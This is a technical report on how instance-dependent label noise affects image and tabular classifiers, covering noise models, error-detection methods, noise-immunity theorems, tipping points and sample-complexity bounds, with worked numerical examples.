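Each draw should assign the label to the class with the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves that class the same, so training has no gradient to follow. The softmax function replaces this rule with a smooth approximation, controlled by a temperature τ. A low temperature keeps the approximation close but makes the gradients erratic, while a high temperature makes the gradients steadier but the approximation less accurate. Collier and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet-21k, a set of photographs in about 21,000 classes. An earlier method by Kendall and Gal is the special case τ = 1.

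In the 2020 version, the noise is independent between classes. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) adds covariances, which describe how the noise on different classes' scores is related. Two Swiss dog breeds in ImageNet, the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher, look very similar, and the model learned an average covariance of −0.24 between them. A negative covariance means that one score tends to rise when the other falls, so the label switches between the two more often. Suppose that the Appenzeller's mean score is one point higher and each score has a variance of 0.5. The covariance raises the variance of the difference between the scores from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.48, which increases the chance that the Entlebucher gets the higher score from 16% to 21%.

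A full covariance matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries per image. Collier and colleagues approximate it as V(x)V(x)ᵀ plus a separate variance for each class, where V(x) has 1,000 rows but only 15 columns. For ImageNet-21k, producing a V(x) with 50 columns would take over 2.2 billion parameters, so they share one V across all images and rescale its rows for each image, which takes about 45 million.

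In 2021, the method reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training and 78.7% with variances alone. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet-21k and by 1.6 points on JFT, a Google dataset of about 300 million images. On WebVision it reached 76.6%, then a record.

These results measure accuracy, not whether the estimated noise was right. Even perfect predictions would not show that it was, because a network with flexible mean scores can produce any class probabilities without extra noise. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on the network's architecture and training. The 2020 version's controlled test on CIFAR-10 also used flip rates that rose from 0% to 60% depending on the class. Collier and colleagues call this noise input-dependent, but it is class-conditional in this report's terms.

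### Learning where labels are predictable

Bi took a more direct approach and trained a separate network to estimate w(x), the weight of the predictable pattern in the formula for fading evidence. A second network, the learner, estimates that pattern, f(x), and r is again the distribution that ignores x. Since nobody records which labels followed the pattern, the training method estimates this for each example:

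γ = w(x) f_y(x) / (w(x) f_y(x) + (1 − w(x)) r_y),

where y is the recorded label. Suppose that w = 0.8, r is even between two classes and the learner gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. A recorded 1 has γ = 0.72/0.82 = 0.88, and a recorded 0 has γ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The learner then trains on every example with γ as its weight, the reliability network trains to predict γ from x, and the method re-estimates r before starting again. With classifiers, training sometimes collapsed, and Bi avoided this by using w instead of γ when estimating r during training.

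Bi tested the method on simulated data with two features and known reliability. The method recovered the map of w(x) and estimated r as 0.41 and 0.59, close to the true 0.40 and 0.60. Its overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier, but it was more accurate where w was higher.

The real data were 15-minute share prices of JPMorgan Chase. The model trained on data up to November 2024 and predicted whether the average price in later intervals would be below the bid, above the ask or between them. Both the new method and an ordinary network were 44% accurate. Examples with higher w tended to be more predictable, but the learner's accuracy exceeded 44% only on those with w of at least 0.9.

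A further experiment raises doubts about the reliability map. Bi added a feature for the price change over the previous interval, which gave the model no new information because it can be calculated exactly from two features the model already had. Overall accuracy was similar, but w became much worse at separating predictable examples from unpredictable ones. Bi lists identifiability among the method's limitations. For example, if 70% of the labels at some x are 1, then w = 1 with f = 0.7 fits perfectly, but so does w = 0.4 with f = 1 and r = 0.5. The method has to rely on w and f varying smoothly across feature space to choose between them, and Bi warns that it may work poorly where they change abruptly.

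### Separate trust scores for the label and its replacement

Some training methods replace doubtful labels with the model's own predictions. They usually compute a single score λ for each example and train on a mixture of λ parts recorded label and 1 − λ parts prediction, so less trust in the label means more trust in the prediction. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) argues that this is unjustified, because the model learned from the same noisy labels and may repeat their errors. Fan and Li found that, for CIFAR-100N images with a high λ, the model's prediction matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time, and 19.2% of the predictions were confident errors.

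Their method, TRACE, gives the recorded label and the prediction separate scores. The label's score combines three signals:

- whether the example's loss is low, which suggests that the label fits the pattern in the data;
- whether the example has similar neighbours in the network's early and late layers;
- whether two networks make the same prediction.

The neighbour comparison relies on wrong labels distorting the later layers most. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped, the share of mislabelled images that were closer to the centre of their wrong class than to the centre of their true class rose from 29.0% after the first block of layers to 99.7% after the last. This does not happen in every network. In MobileNetV2, which is smaller, the share after the last block was only 20.9%.

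TRACE weights the label by its score s and the prediction by (1 − s)t, where t is the prediction's score, the model's highest class probability. For s = 0.2 and t = 0.3, the single-score method would give the prediction a weight of 0.8, while TRACE gives it 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The total weight is then 0.44 instead of 1, so an example with a doubtful label and a doubtful prediction counts less in training.

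On CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped at random, TRACE raised the accuracy of the model's predictions for low-scoring mislabelled images from 72.92% to 84.70%. With CIFAR-100N's human labels, that accuracy rose only from 59.68% to 60.38%. Separating the scores also had a small effect on test accuracy, raising it from 76.58% to 76.89% with the label's score held fixed. The improved label score alone had raised it from 75.68% to 76.22%. The prediction's score is still the model's own confidence, so it can't filter out confident errors like the 19.2% on CIFAR-100N. Fan and Li describe this score as a filter, not as proof that the prediction is correct.

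### Hard but correct examples

Methods that look for labels to which the model gives low probability also flag correct labels on unusual or ambiguous examples. This happened with CIFAR-10's owls and in Northcutt and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews, where the method flagged the correct one-star label on "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" and treated the review as five-star. The model used averaged word meanings and did not detect the sarcasm.

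An error detector's flags are least accurate where labels are least reliable. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong in an easy region and 25% in a hard one, and a detector finds 80% of the wrong labels in each. It also flags 2% of the correct labels in the easy region and 40% in the hard region, where the model is often unsure. In the easy region, the detector correctly flags 4% of all labels and wrongly flags 1.9%, so about two thirds of its flags are right. In the hard region, it correctly flags 20% and wrongly flags 30%, so most of its flags are wrong even though the error rate is five times as high.

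Discarding the flagged examples also changes which part of feature space the classifier learns from. Berthon and colleagues showed this with three classes arranged in concentric rings and labels that were wrong more often towards the top. They trained a network on the examples with the lowest loss, as Co-Teaching does. After ten epochs, the selected half came mostly from the bottom, so the network trained on few examples from the top, even correctly labelled ones.

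Extra signals help only partly. Fan and Li compared examples with similar losses and found that those whose neighbours stayed the same between layers were more likely to have correct labels. But they add that correctly labelled examples near a class boundary, and unusual members of a class, can also change neighbours as the network learns finer distinctions, so they use the signal to adjust a score and not to decide whether a label is wrong. The other methods' scores are also safer for choosing which labels to check first than for deleting labels.

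### Checking the estimates

The most direct way to check these estimates is to relabel a sample and see whether labels with an estimated reliability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The blind relabelling from the cat audit works here too, with examples binned by estimated reliability instead of split into near and far groups. Drawing the same number at random from each bin covers the whole range of estimates. If the estimates are accurate, the share of recorded labels that match the new ones in each bin should be close to the bin's average estimate.

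Suppose that relabelling 200 examples per bin gives these results:

| Estimated reliability | Share of dataset | Average estimate | Recorded labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 30% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Above 0.95 | 40% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The scores rank the bins correctly but are too extreme. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points in the lowest bin and 1.9 in the highest, so chance does not explain either gap. The lowest bin contains many hard but correctly labeled examples. In the highest bin, 8% of labels are wrong instead of the expected 2%, probably because the model learned the same labeling mistakes. About a fifth of all wrong labels are in this bin, and someone who checked only the low scores would miss them.

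Neither problem is visible in the overall noise rate. Weighted by bin size, the scores give a rate of 17.9% and the relabelling gives 16.4%, a difference of about one standard error. A simple correction is to replace each score with the share of wrong labels observed in its bin.

The bins can also hide differences between classes. If the scores are too high for cats and too low for trucks, the errors may cancel, so the comparison is worth repeating within each large class. "Unclear" answers need their own column, because a low-scoring bin with many of them contains ambiguous examples as well as mistakes.

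The right check depends on what the method estimates. Estimated vote shares have to be compared with a second set of votes from new people. For T(x), one can take the examples relabelled as cats and compare how often each recorded label occurs among them with the average of the cat rows of their estimated T(x), separately for clear and blurred photographs. Instance-confidence values only rank the examples, so one can check whether the share of correct labels rises from the lowest bin to the highest.

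## When noisy labels still point to the right class

To classify well, a learner needs only the most probable clean label at each x, not the full clean posterior. Noise-ignorant training, which fits a classifier to the recorded labels as if they were all correct, finds the most probable recorded label instead. With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, label errors therefore reduce accuracy only where these two labels differ, and elsewhere the learner can ignore how reliable individual labels are.

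### Two classes that flip at the same rate

Suppose that at each x both classes flip at the same rate ρ(x). This rate may vary in any way across feature space but stays below one half. The formula for the noisy posterior becomes η̃(x) = ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x)) η(x). Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

Since 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, the noise can move η̃(x) towards one half but leaves it on the same side as η(x), so the Bayes classifier stays the same. Menon and colleagues prove this and also bound the excess risk of imperfect classifiers. If a classifier's excess risk on the recorded labels is r, its excess risk on the clean labels is at most r/(1 − 2ρ_max), where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any x. If ρ_max is 0.38, an excess of one percentage point on the recorded labels means at most 4.2 points on the clean ones.

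The result holds only for a cut-off of one half. For any other cut-off t, Menon and colleagues show that η(x) > t is equivalent to η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). Suppose a doctor wants to refer every patient whose risk of cancer is above 10%. Where 20% of diagnoses flip, the matching cut-off for the noisy posterior is 26%, and where 40% flip it is 42%. The doctor therefore needs to know ρ(x), not just that it is below one half. The same problem affects balanced accuracy, whose best cut-off depends on how common each class is. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training with Noisy Labels*, also find that training with noisy labels can preserve accuracy without giving calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match the actual frequencies.

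### Classifiers that cannot treat every x separately

The proof also assumes that the classifier can make a separate decision at every x. Menon and colleagues show that, up to a constant, a classifier's clean error equals its error on the recorded labels after weighting each example by 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)). Ordinary training leaves out these weights, so it underweights regions with unreliable labels. A flexible classifier can still classify each region correctly, but a simple one may have to accept more errors in one region to reduce them in another.

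Suppose a classifier has to give groups A and C of the four-group example the same answer. With clean labels, 31% of their members belong to class 1, so the classifier should predict 0, which is right for 69% of them. If 45% of the labels in A are flipped and none in C, the share of recorded 1s becomes 45.2% in A and 60% in C, or 52.6% overall. The classifier then predicts 1, which is right for only 31% of members, although the majority label in each group has not changed.

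Uniform noise cannot cause this reversal, because it gives every example the same weight. If two classes flip at a constant rate ρ, a classifier with error R on clean labels has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R on the recorded labels, so the better of two classifiers still looks better. Diochnos calls this hypothesis-ordering preservation. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) studies a method that combines many simple rules into a classifier. The method's error bound includes the variance of the flip probabilities, which is zero under uniform noise. Because this is an upper bound, it allows for harm from varying noise but does not prove that any occurs.

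Even when uniform noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, some training methods fail to find it. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) examines linear discriminant analysis, which treats each class as a normal distribution and places a straight boundary using the estimated class sizes, means and spread. Wrong labels distort all three estimates. In the paper's example, 90% of cases belong to class 0, and 30% of the labels flip at random. The Bayes classifier has an error of 7.0%, while the paper's formula gives an error of about 8.6% for discriminant analysis with unlimited data. Discriminant analysis detects only about 16% of class 1 cases, compared with 46% for the Bayes classifier. Its boundary has the right direction but the wrong position. Apart from special cases, the position is right only if the classes are equally common.

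### When the two flip rates differ

If the classes flip at different rates, the formula for the noisy posterior has a second term:

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) (η(x) − 1/2) + (ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))/2.

The second term pushes the probability towards the class that flips less. Where the two rates add up to less than one, Cannings and colleagues show that the favoured class stays the same if

(ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))) < 1.

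The condition is strictest near the boundary, where 2η(x) − 1 is close to zero. When class 1 flips at 0.4 and class 0 never does, the left side is 0.4/(0.96 × 0.6) = 0.69 in group D and 0.4/(0.2 × 0.6) = 3.3 in group C. The noisy labels therefore still point to the right class in D but not in C. In A and B the left side is negative, because the noise favours class 0, which was already the more likely class.

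Class-conditional noise can thus move a decision boundary that feature-dependent noise does not. The feature-dependent process that concentrates errors in groups B and C doesn't change any decision, because labels in both classes flip equally often within every group.

Label errors can even help. Cannings and colleagues consider an annotator who is more likely to mislabel a class 0 case the more it looks like class 1, and the reverse for class 1 cases. If the probability of mislabelling rises steeply enough across the boundary, nearby recorded labels match the Bayes classifier's choice more often than the true labels do. For an annotator who mislabels 20% of cases at the boundary, that probability must rise there by more than 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of η(x). With enough data, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier then has a lower excess risk with these labels than with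 correct ones, because the errors remove some of the randomness in the true labels that the features cannot predict.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues define a single number for how clearly the recorded labels favour the right class at x, compared with the clean labels. For any number of classes, the relative signal strength is

M(x) = min over j of (max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)) / (max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)),

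where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each class j, the numerator is the lead of the most common recorded label over j, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable clean label over j. The minimum picks the class against which the noise has reduced the lead most.

Suppose an image certainly belongs to class 2 of three, but its recorded labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Noise has reduced class 2's lead over class 1 from 1 to 0.3 and its lead over class 3 from 1 to 0.5, so the relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the recorded labels favoured class 3 instead, the ratio for j = 3 would have a zero numerator and a positive denominator, making the relative signal strength zero. Ties aside, it is zero exactly where the noise changes the favoured class.

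With two classes, the definition reduces to (η̃ − 1/2)/(η − 1/2), or zero where this ratio is negative. If both classes flip at the same rate, it equals 1 − 2ρ(x). In the four-group example, the values are:

| Labelling process | A | B | C | D | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every label flips at 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Flips at 0.38 in B and C, at 0.02 in A and D | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0 |
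| Class 1 flips at 0.4, class 0 never | 1.02 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Flips at 0.8 in D, none elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

With unlimited data, accuracy falls only where the signal is zero. Where the signal is between 0 and 1, the right class is still the most common recorded label, but by a smaller margin than with clean labels, so a learner needs more examples to identify it. Where the signal is above 1, as in group B when only class 1 flips, the margin is larger than with clean labels.

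A zero does not show how much the noise lowers accuracy. Reversing a decision at x lowers expected accuracy there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is 0.2 in group C and 0.96 in group D. Each group is a quarter of the population, so overall accuracy falls by 0.05 for group C and 0.24 for group D.

Relative signal strength also differs from an ordinary distance between distributions. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a clean posterior of (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) and two noisy versions, (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The second version is much closer to the clean posterior by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. But its relative signal strength is slightly lower, 0.67 against 0.69, because the top class loses 33% of its lead over the runner-up, while in the first version it loses at most 31% of its lead over any class.

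### Immunity with more than two classes

A classification problem is immune to its label noise if the most probable recorded label equals the most probable clean label at every x. Zhu and colleagues prove two theorems about which transition matrices guarantee this.

The first theorem covers classes that do not overlap. In this case, immunity holds if and only if every diagonal entry of T(x) is the largest in its row. If an example certainly belongs to class i, its noisy posterior is row i of T(x), so the right class is the most probable noisy label exactly when T_ii(x) is the largest entry in that row. The right label does not need a majority. With ten classes, the problem is still immune when 11% of the labels are right and about 9.9% go to each wrong class.

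The second theorem allows any amount of overlap. To protect every possible clean posterior, the flips at each x must go to all the wrong classes equally often, and every class must flip at the same rate:

T_ii(x) = 1 − ε(x) and T_ij(x) = ε(x)/(K − 1) for j ≠ i, with ε(x) < (K − 1)/K.

The rate ε(x) can still vary with x. At each x, these flips multiply every class's probability by the same positive number and add the same constant, so the order of the classes stays the same. The rate at other points doesn't affect this order.

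The condition is necessary because the noise must preserve ties between leading classes. If it broke a tie between i and j in favour of j, it would also reverse a very small lead for i. Suppose first that i and j each have a clean probability of one half. The tie survives only if

T_ii + T_ji = T_ij + T_jj.

If i, j and a third class k each have probability one third, the same argument gives T_ii + T_ji + T_ki = T_ij + T_jj + T_kj. Subtracting the first equation leaves T_ki = T_kj, so class k must flip to i and j equally often. This holds for any three classes, so each class must flip to all the others equally often. The first equation then implies that every class has the same total flip rate.

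A small amount of uneven noise can do more harm than a large amount of even noise. Suppose that photographs with certain features show a cat 40% of the time, a dog 35% and a fox 25%. If 10% of the cat labels are changed to "dog", the recorded shares are 36% cat, 39% dog and 25% fox. Only 4% of the labels are wrong, but "dog" is now the most common. If instead half of the labels in each class flip, split evenly between the two wrong classes, the shares are 35% cat, 33.75% dog and 31.25% fox, and "cat" is still the most common.

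Variation across x is therefore harmless by itself for a flexible classifier with unlimited data. The favoured class changes when flips are uneven and the classes overlap, or when the flip rate at some x is high enough to reverse the label even where the true class is certain. Group D is an example of the second case, as are the construction cranes that a web search labels "bird". Islam and colleagues show how this can happen gradually as inputs degrade. When random pixel errors fill the gaps in a handwritten 5, it comes to look like an 8, and labellers who see only the degraded digit have good reason to choose the wrong class.

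People rarely spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. However, most photographs in a set like CIFAR-10 clearly show one class, so the condition for classes without overlap is more relevant there. Label noise can more easily change the most likely class of images that are ambiguous even with correct labels.

### Tipping points

Oyen and colleagues define the tipping point as the noise rate above which the right class is no longer the most common recorded label. Under uniform noise with c classes, the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, or 99.9% for a thousand classes. At that rate the recorded labels carry no information, and above it the right class is the least common label. Zhu and colleagues saw the expected sharp drops in accuracy at noise rates near 50% in a simulated two-class problem and near 90% with ten classes of handwritten digits.

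The right class loses its lead at a lower noise rate if each class flips to only a few others. Suppose an image certainly belongs to one class, and a share ε of its labels is split equally among s wrong classes. The right class keeps 1 − ε and each of these s classes gets ε/s, so the right class loses its lead at ε = s/(s + 1). If every class flips to just one other, this is one half, no matter how many classes there are.

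Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Oyen and colleagues flipped labels between classes with similar-looking images, then trained networks with several methods designed for noisy labels. One was confident learning, which removes suspected errors before training. Its accuracy on clean test labels was:

| Classes that each class flips to | Tipping point | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
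| 1 | 50% | 83.39% | 21.74% | 4.51% |
| 2 | 67% | 86.27% | 73.06% | 7.96% |
| 5 | 83% | 86.66% | 81.73% | 50.69% |

Large drops occur around the predicted tipping points. Accuracies below 10% are worse than guessing, because the labels consistently point to the wrong class.

Oyen and colleagues also give a formula for the noisy posterior under this kind of noise:

η̃_k(x) = η_k(x) (1 − ε(s + 1)/s) + ε/s.

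The paper prints the formula as an equality, but it is only an upper bound when classes overlap. The formula assumes that a share ε/s of the labels of every other class present at x flips to class k. But each class flips to only s others, which may not include k. Suppose an image is a dog with probability 0.6 and a horse with probability 0.4, and that 30% of dog labels flip to cat and 30% of horse labels flip to deer. The formula gives "dog" a recorded share of 0.54, but the true share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In the paper's appendix, the proof of a related result uses an inequality at the corresponding step.

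When classes overlap, the most common recorded label can also become wrong at a noise rate below one half. Suppose a group of photographs shows a cat 40% of the time, a dog 35% and a fox 25%, and that cat labels flip to dog, dog to fox and fox to cat, all at the same rate ε. The recorded share of "cat" is then 0.40(1 − ε) + 0.25ε, and that of "dog" is 0.35(1 − ε) + 0.40ε. These are equal at ε = 0.25, so "dog" becomes the most common label once more than a quarter of the labels flip.

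### Flips near the boundary and far from it

Oyen and colleagues found in experiments on artificial data that label errors far from the boundary between classes did the most harm, even at 10% or 20% noise. The data had up to ten normally distributed classes, some overlapping and some well separated. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units on 100 examples per class, in five separate runs. They compared five kinds of feature-dependent noise. In one, every label is equally likely to flip, and the features affect only which wrong class replaces it. In the other four, the features also affect which labels flip.

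When the features affected only the choice of wrong class, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy under class-conditional noise. Using the features to choose which labels to flip had a much larger effect. In five-dimensional data, the accuracy gap between feature-dependent and class-conditional noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

The paper's abstract attributes the harm to noise that "targets decision boundaries", which can be reconciled with the finding about errors far from the boundary if "decision boundaries" includes any that the noise creates. The introduction says that the worst flips "create noisy class boundaries far from the true class boundaries". In the four-group example, the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 in both C and D, so no boundary lies between them. Flipping 80% of D's labels creates one there, far from the true boundary between B and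 C.

The harm from label flips depends partly on how much accuracy each reversed decision loses. Suppose that only the leading class at x flips, always to the runner-up. The decision reverses when the flip rate exceeds (η_k − η_j)/(2η_k), where η_k is the probability of the leading class and η_j that of the runner-up. This threshold is one half when the label is certain but only one sixth for a 60–40 split. Decisions near the boundary are therefore easier to reverse, but each reversal loses less accuracy. At 60–40, a reversal lowers the classifier's accuracy at x from 60% to 40%, whereas when the label is certain, accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

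Flips near the boundary also tend to cancel out, because both classes are common there and errors go in both directions. Far from the boundary, nearly all examples belong to one class, so nearly all errors go in the same direction. Flipping 51% of the labels in group D would make 12.75% of all labels wrong, reverse the group's decision, and lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. Flipping 51% of the labels in both B and C would make 25.5% of all labels wrong but lower accuracy by only 10 points.

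Errors far from the boundary must also be concentrated to change the decisions there. If 20% of the labels flip everywhere in A and D, the decisions stay the same. Oyen and colleagues' experiments support this caution. When they based the flips on each CIFAR-10 image's visual distance from other classes, confident learning reached 88.5% to 88.6% accuracy at 20% noise, almost the same as under class-conditional noise. At 40% noise, its accuracy was 0.6 to 2.0 points lower than under class-conditional noise. Other methods varied more. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, was up to 8 points worse with the feature-dependent labels, while a method with a noise-resistant loss function was 17 points better in one setting, 74.7% against 57.4%.

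### How much harm the noise can do

The noise rate alone limits how much label noise can increase a classifier's error on clean labels. If a share r of the labels is wrong, any classifier's error on the recorded labels differs from its clean error by at most r. The clean error of the best classifier for the recorded labels is therefore at most 2r higher than that of the Bayes classifier. In the four-group example, r is 0.2, so the limit is 0.4, and the actual increases range from 0 to 0.24.

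Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, ask whether a better method could avoid this loss. They prove that noise-ignorant training has an excess risk of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes with more data, where ρ is an upper bound on ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x) at every x. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If every label flips with probability 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and the bound is 1.2, which exceeds the highest possible error, although the actual loss is zero.

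Their lower bound is more informative. For any method that uses only noisy labels, some distribution and noise process lead to an expected excess risk of at least ρ/16, however much data the method has. The proof uses a feature space with three points. One point certainly belongs to class 1 and one certainly belongs to class 0, so both classes have anchor points. At the third point, there are two possibilities:

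- The clean probability of class 1 is 1/(2 − ρ), and class 1 flips at rate ρ/2.
- The clean probability of class 1 is (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ), and class 0 flips at rate ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and 20% of one class's labels flip. The recorded labels split evenly in both cases, so no amount of data can show which class is more common. Im and Grigas conclude that, without further assumptions, training that ignores the noise achieves the best possible dependence on the noise level. They make an exception for noise that depends only on the features, because it leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged.

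Zhu and colleagues replace the highest noise level with the share of the data where the signal is weak. If the relative signal strength is at most some positive κ on a share ε of the data, noise-ignorant training has an excess risk of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With K classes, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an excess risk below (1 − 1/K)ε. The proof includes a point where every example is labeled 1 whatever its clean class, so a learner can only guess the class there.

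For both harmful processes in the four-group example, ε is 0.25 at a low enough κ. That is close to the actual loss of 0.24 when D's labels flip, but five times the loss of 0.05 when only class 1 flips, because reversing the decision in C adds little risk. The main theorem of Cannings and colleagues applies to neither process, since it requires that the noise not change the favoured class anywhere. A version in their appendix drops this requirement and adds a term for the clean excess risk of the best classifier for the recorded labels. In the example, this term is exactly 0.24 when D's labels flip and 0.05 when only class 1 flips.

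These lower bounds describe the worst case for a learner who knows nothing about the noise. A learner who knows that class 1 labels flip with probability 0.4 and class 0 labels never flip can divide each noisy posterior for class 1 by 0.6. This raises group C's probability from 0.36 to its true value of 0.60 and corrects the decision.

### An estimate for human labels

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how often real labelling errors change the favoured class, using CIFAR-10N's "Worst" labels, 40.21% of which are wrong. For images that clearly show one class, the favoured class can change only where at least half of the labels are wrong, so a noise rate of 40.21% could change it for up to 80% of these images.

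To estimate the actual share, they described each image with features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the "Worst" labels, and used their predicted probabilities as estimates of η(x) and η̃(x). They calculated the relative signal strength for the test images and, based on the results, conjecture that this strength is zero for at most about 4% of the data.

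The noisy-label classifier's accuracy is consistent with this estimate. It classified 95.71% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for a classifier trained on the majority vote of the three annotators. But this accuracy is not independent evidence for the estimate, which relies on the same kind of classifier and the same features.

The 4% figure depends on how well the two classifiers estimate the posteriors. A linear classifier uses the same weights for all images, so it may miss a small group of similar images that most annotators mislabel, which would make the figure too low. Because the training labels are noisy and limited in number, the two classifiers can also favour different classes for an image when the true posteriors favour the same one, which would make the figure too high. The share may also be smaller for labels from a single annotator, because wrong answers were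 deliberately selected for the "Worst" set.

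## What uneven noise costs in data and computation

Even when label noise leaves the most probable class unchanged at every x, it makes that class harder to identify from a finite dataset. The difficulty depends on the margin, the distance between the noisy posterior and one half. In groups B and C of the four-group example, the margin is 0.10 with clean labels. Uniform label flips at a rate of 0.2 reduce it to 0.06, and the process that concentrates errors in those two groups reduces it to 0.024.

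Suppose a learner takes the majority of n recorded labels in a group with margin m. By Hoeffding's inequality, it picks the wrong class with probability at most e^(−2nm²). The number of labels needed for a given reliability therefore grows with 1/m². For a 95% chance of the right majority, ln 20/(2m²) labels are enough:

| Labelling process | Margin in B and C | Labels needed per group | Margin in A and D | Labels needed per group |
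|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.10 | 150 | 0.48 | 7 |
| Every label flips at 0.2 | 0.06 | 416 | 0.288 | 18 |
| Flips at 0.38 in B and C, at 0.02 in A and D | 0.024 | 2,600 | 0.461 | 7 |

Uniform noise multiplies the number of labels needed in B and C by 2.8, and the concentrated errors multiply it by 17. The label counts from Hoeffding's inequality are more than twice the true ones, but their ratios are nearly the same.

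A wrong decision lowers overall accuracy least in the groups that need the most labels. With 100 labels per group, the majority in B or C is wrong about 2% of the time with clean labels, 11% under uniform noise and 32% under concentrated errors. Each wrong decision lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, so the expected losses for the two groups together are only 0.2, 1.1 and 3.2 points.

### Two ways to limit the noise

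Learning theorists usually assume one of two limits on the noise. Both limits apply to η̃(x), which describes the labels the learner sees, so class overlap counts the same as labelling mistakes.

Under bounded noise, or Massart noise, the noisy posterior η̃(x) stays away from one half. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write this condition as |2η̃(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x, where h > 0. If the classes do not overlap and no flip rate exceeds ρ_max, then h = 1 − 2ρ_max. In the four-group example, h is 0.12 under uniform noise and 0.048 under the concentrated errors.

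Tsybakov noise allows the noisy posterior to reach one half but limits how much of the data can lie near it:

P(|η̃(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C tᵃ for every t > 0.

When a = 0, the condition restricts nothing, and the larger a is, the less data can lie near one half. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use this exponent in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) write it as α/(1 − α) in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, so a = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2. The linear model of Menon and colleagues, in which the flip rate is one half on the separator and falls with distance, is an example of Tsybakov noise that is not bounded. If the examples are not concentrated near the separator, the share with a flip rate within t of one half is roughly proportional to t, so a = 1.

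The two conditions lead to different learning rates. In the table below, V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with d features, V is d + 1. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Condition on the recorded labels | Excess risk after n examples | Reduction from 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
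| None | √(V/n) | 10 times |
| Tsybakov noise with a = 1 | (V/n)^(2/3) | 22 times |
| Bounded noise | V/(nh) | 100 times |

All three rates assume that the family contains the Bayes classifier. The last applies only when h is above √(V/n), because a smaller h is too weak a restriction to help.

To see why margins speed up learning, suppose a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share q of the data. If bounded noise keeps every margin at least h, the classifier's excess risk is at least hq. Only examples where the two disagree affect the comparison, so the measured difference in their errors on n examples varies by about √(q/n). The worse classifier can have the lower measured error by chance only if hq is not much larger than √(q/n), which limits its excess risk to about 1/(nh). Without a limit on the noise, a classifier can disagree on most of the data with margins around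 1/√n and have an excess risk of about 1/√n.

Bounded noise describes uneven noise crudely, because the worst x determines h. Audibert and Tsybakov show how the other condition takes account of easier regions. Examples with a margin of at most δ make up at most a share Cδᵃ of the data, and a wrong decision on one of them raises the chance of error by at most 2δ. Together they add at most 2Cδ^(1+a) to the error rate of the best possible classifier, so the learner only has to estimate η̃(x) accurately enough to get the rest right. If η̃ is also smooth enough, the excess error of a classifier that estimates it and picks the more likely class can even shrink faster than 1/n.

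Hanneke and colleagues settled a twenty-year-old question by proving that learning under Tsybakov noise does not require an extra logarithmic factor. Their algorithm divides feature space into regions with roughly different noise levels and chooses a classifier that meets a separate error limit in each. For linear classifiers under bounded noise, however, Massart and Nédélec's lower bound includes a logarithmic factor.

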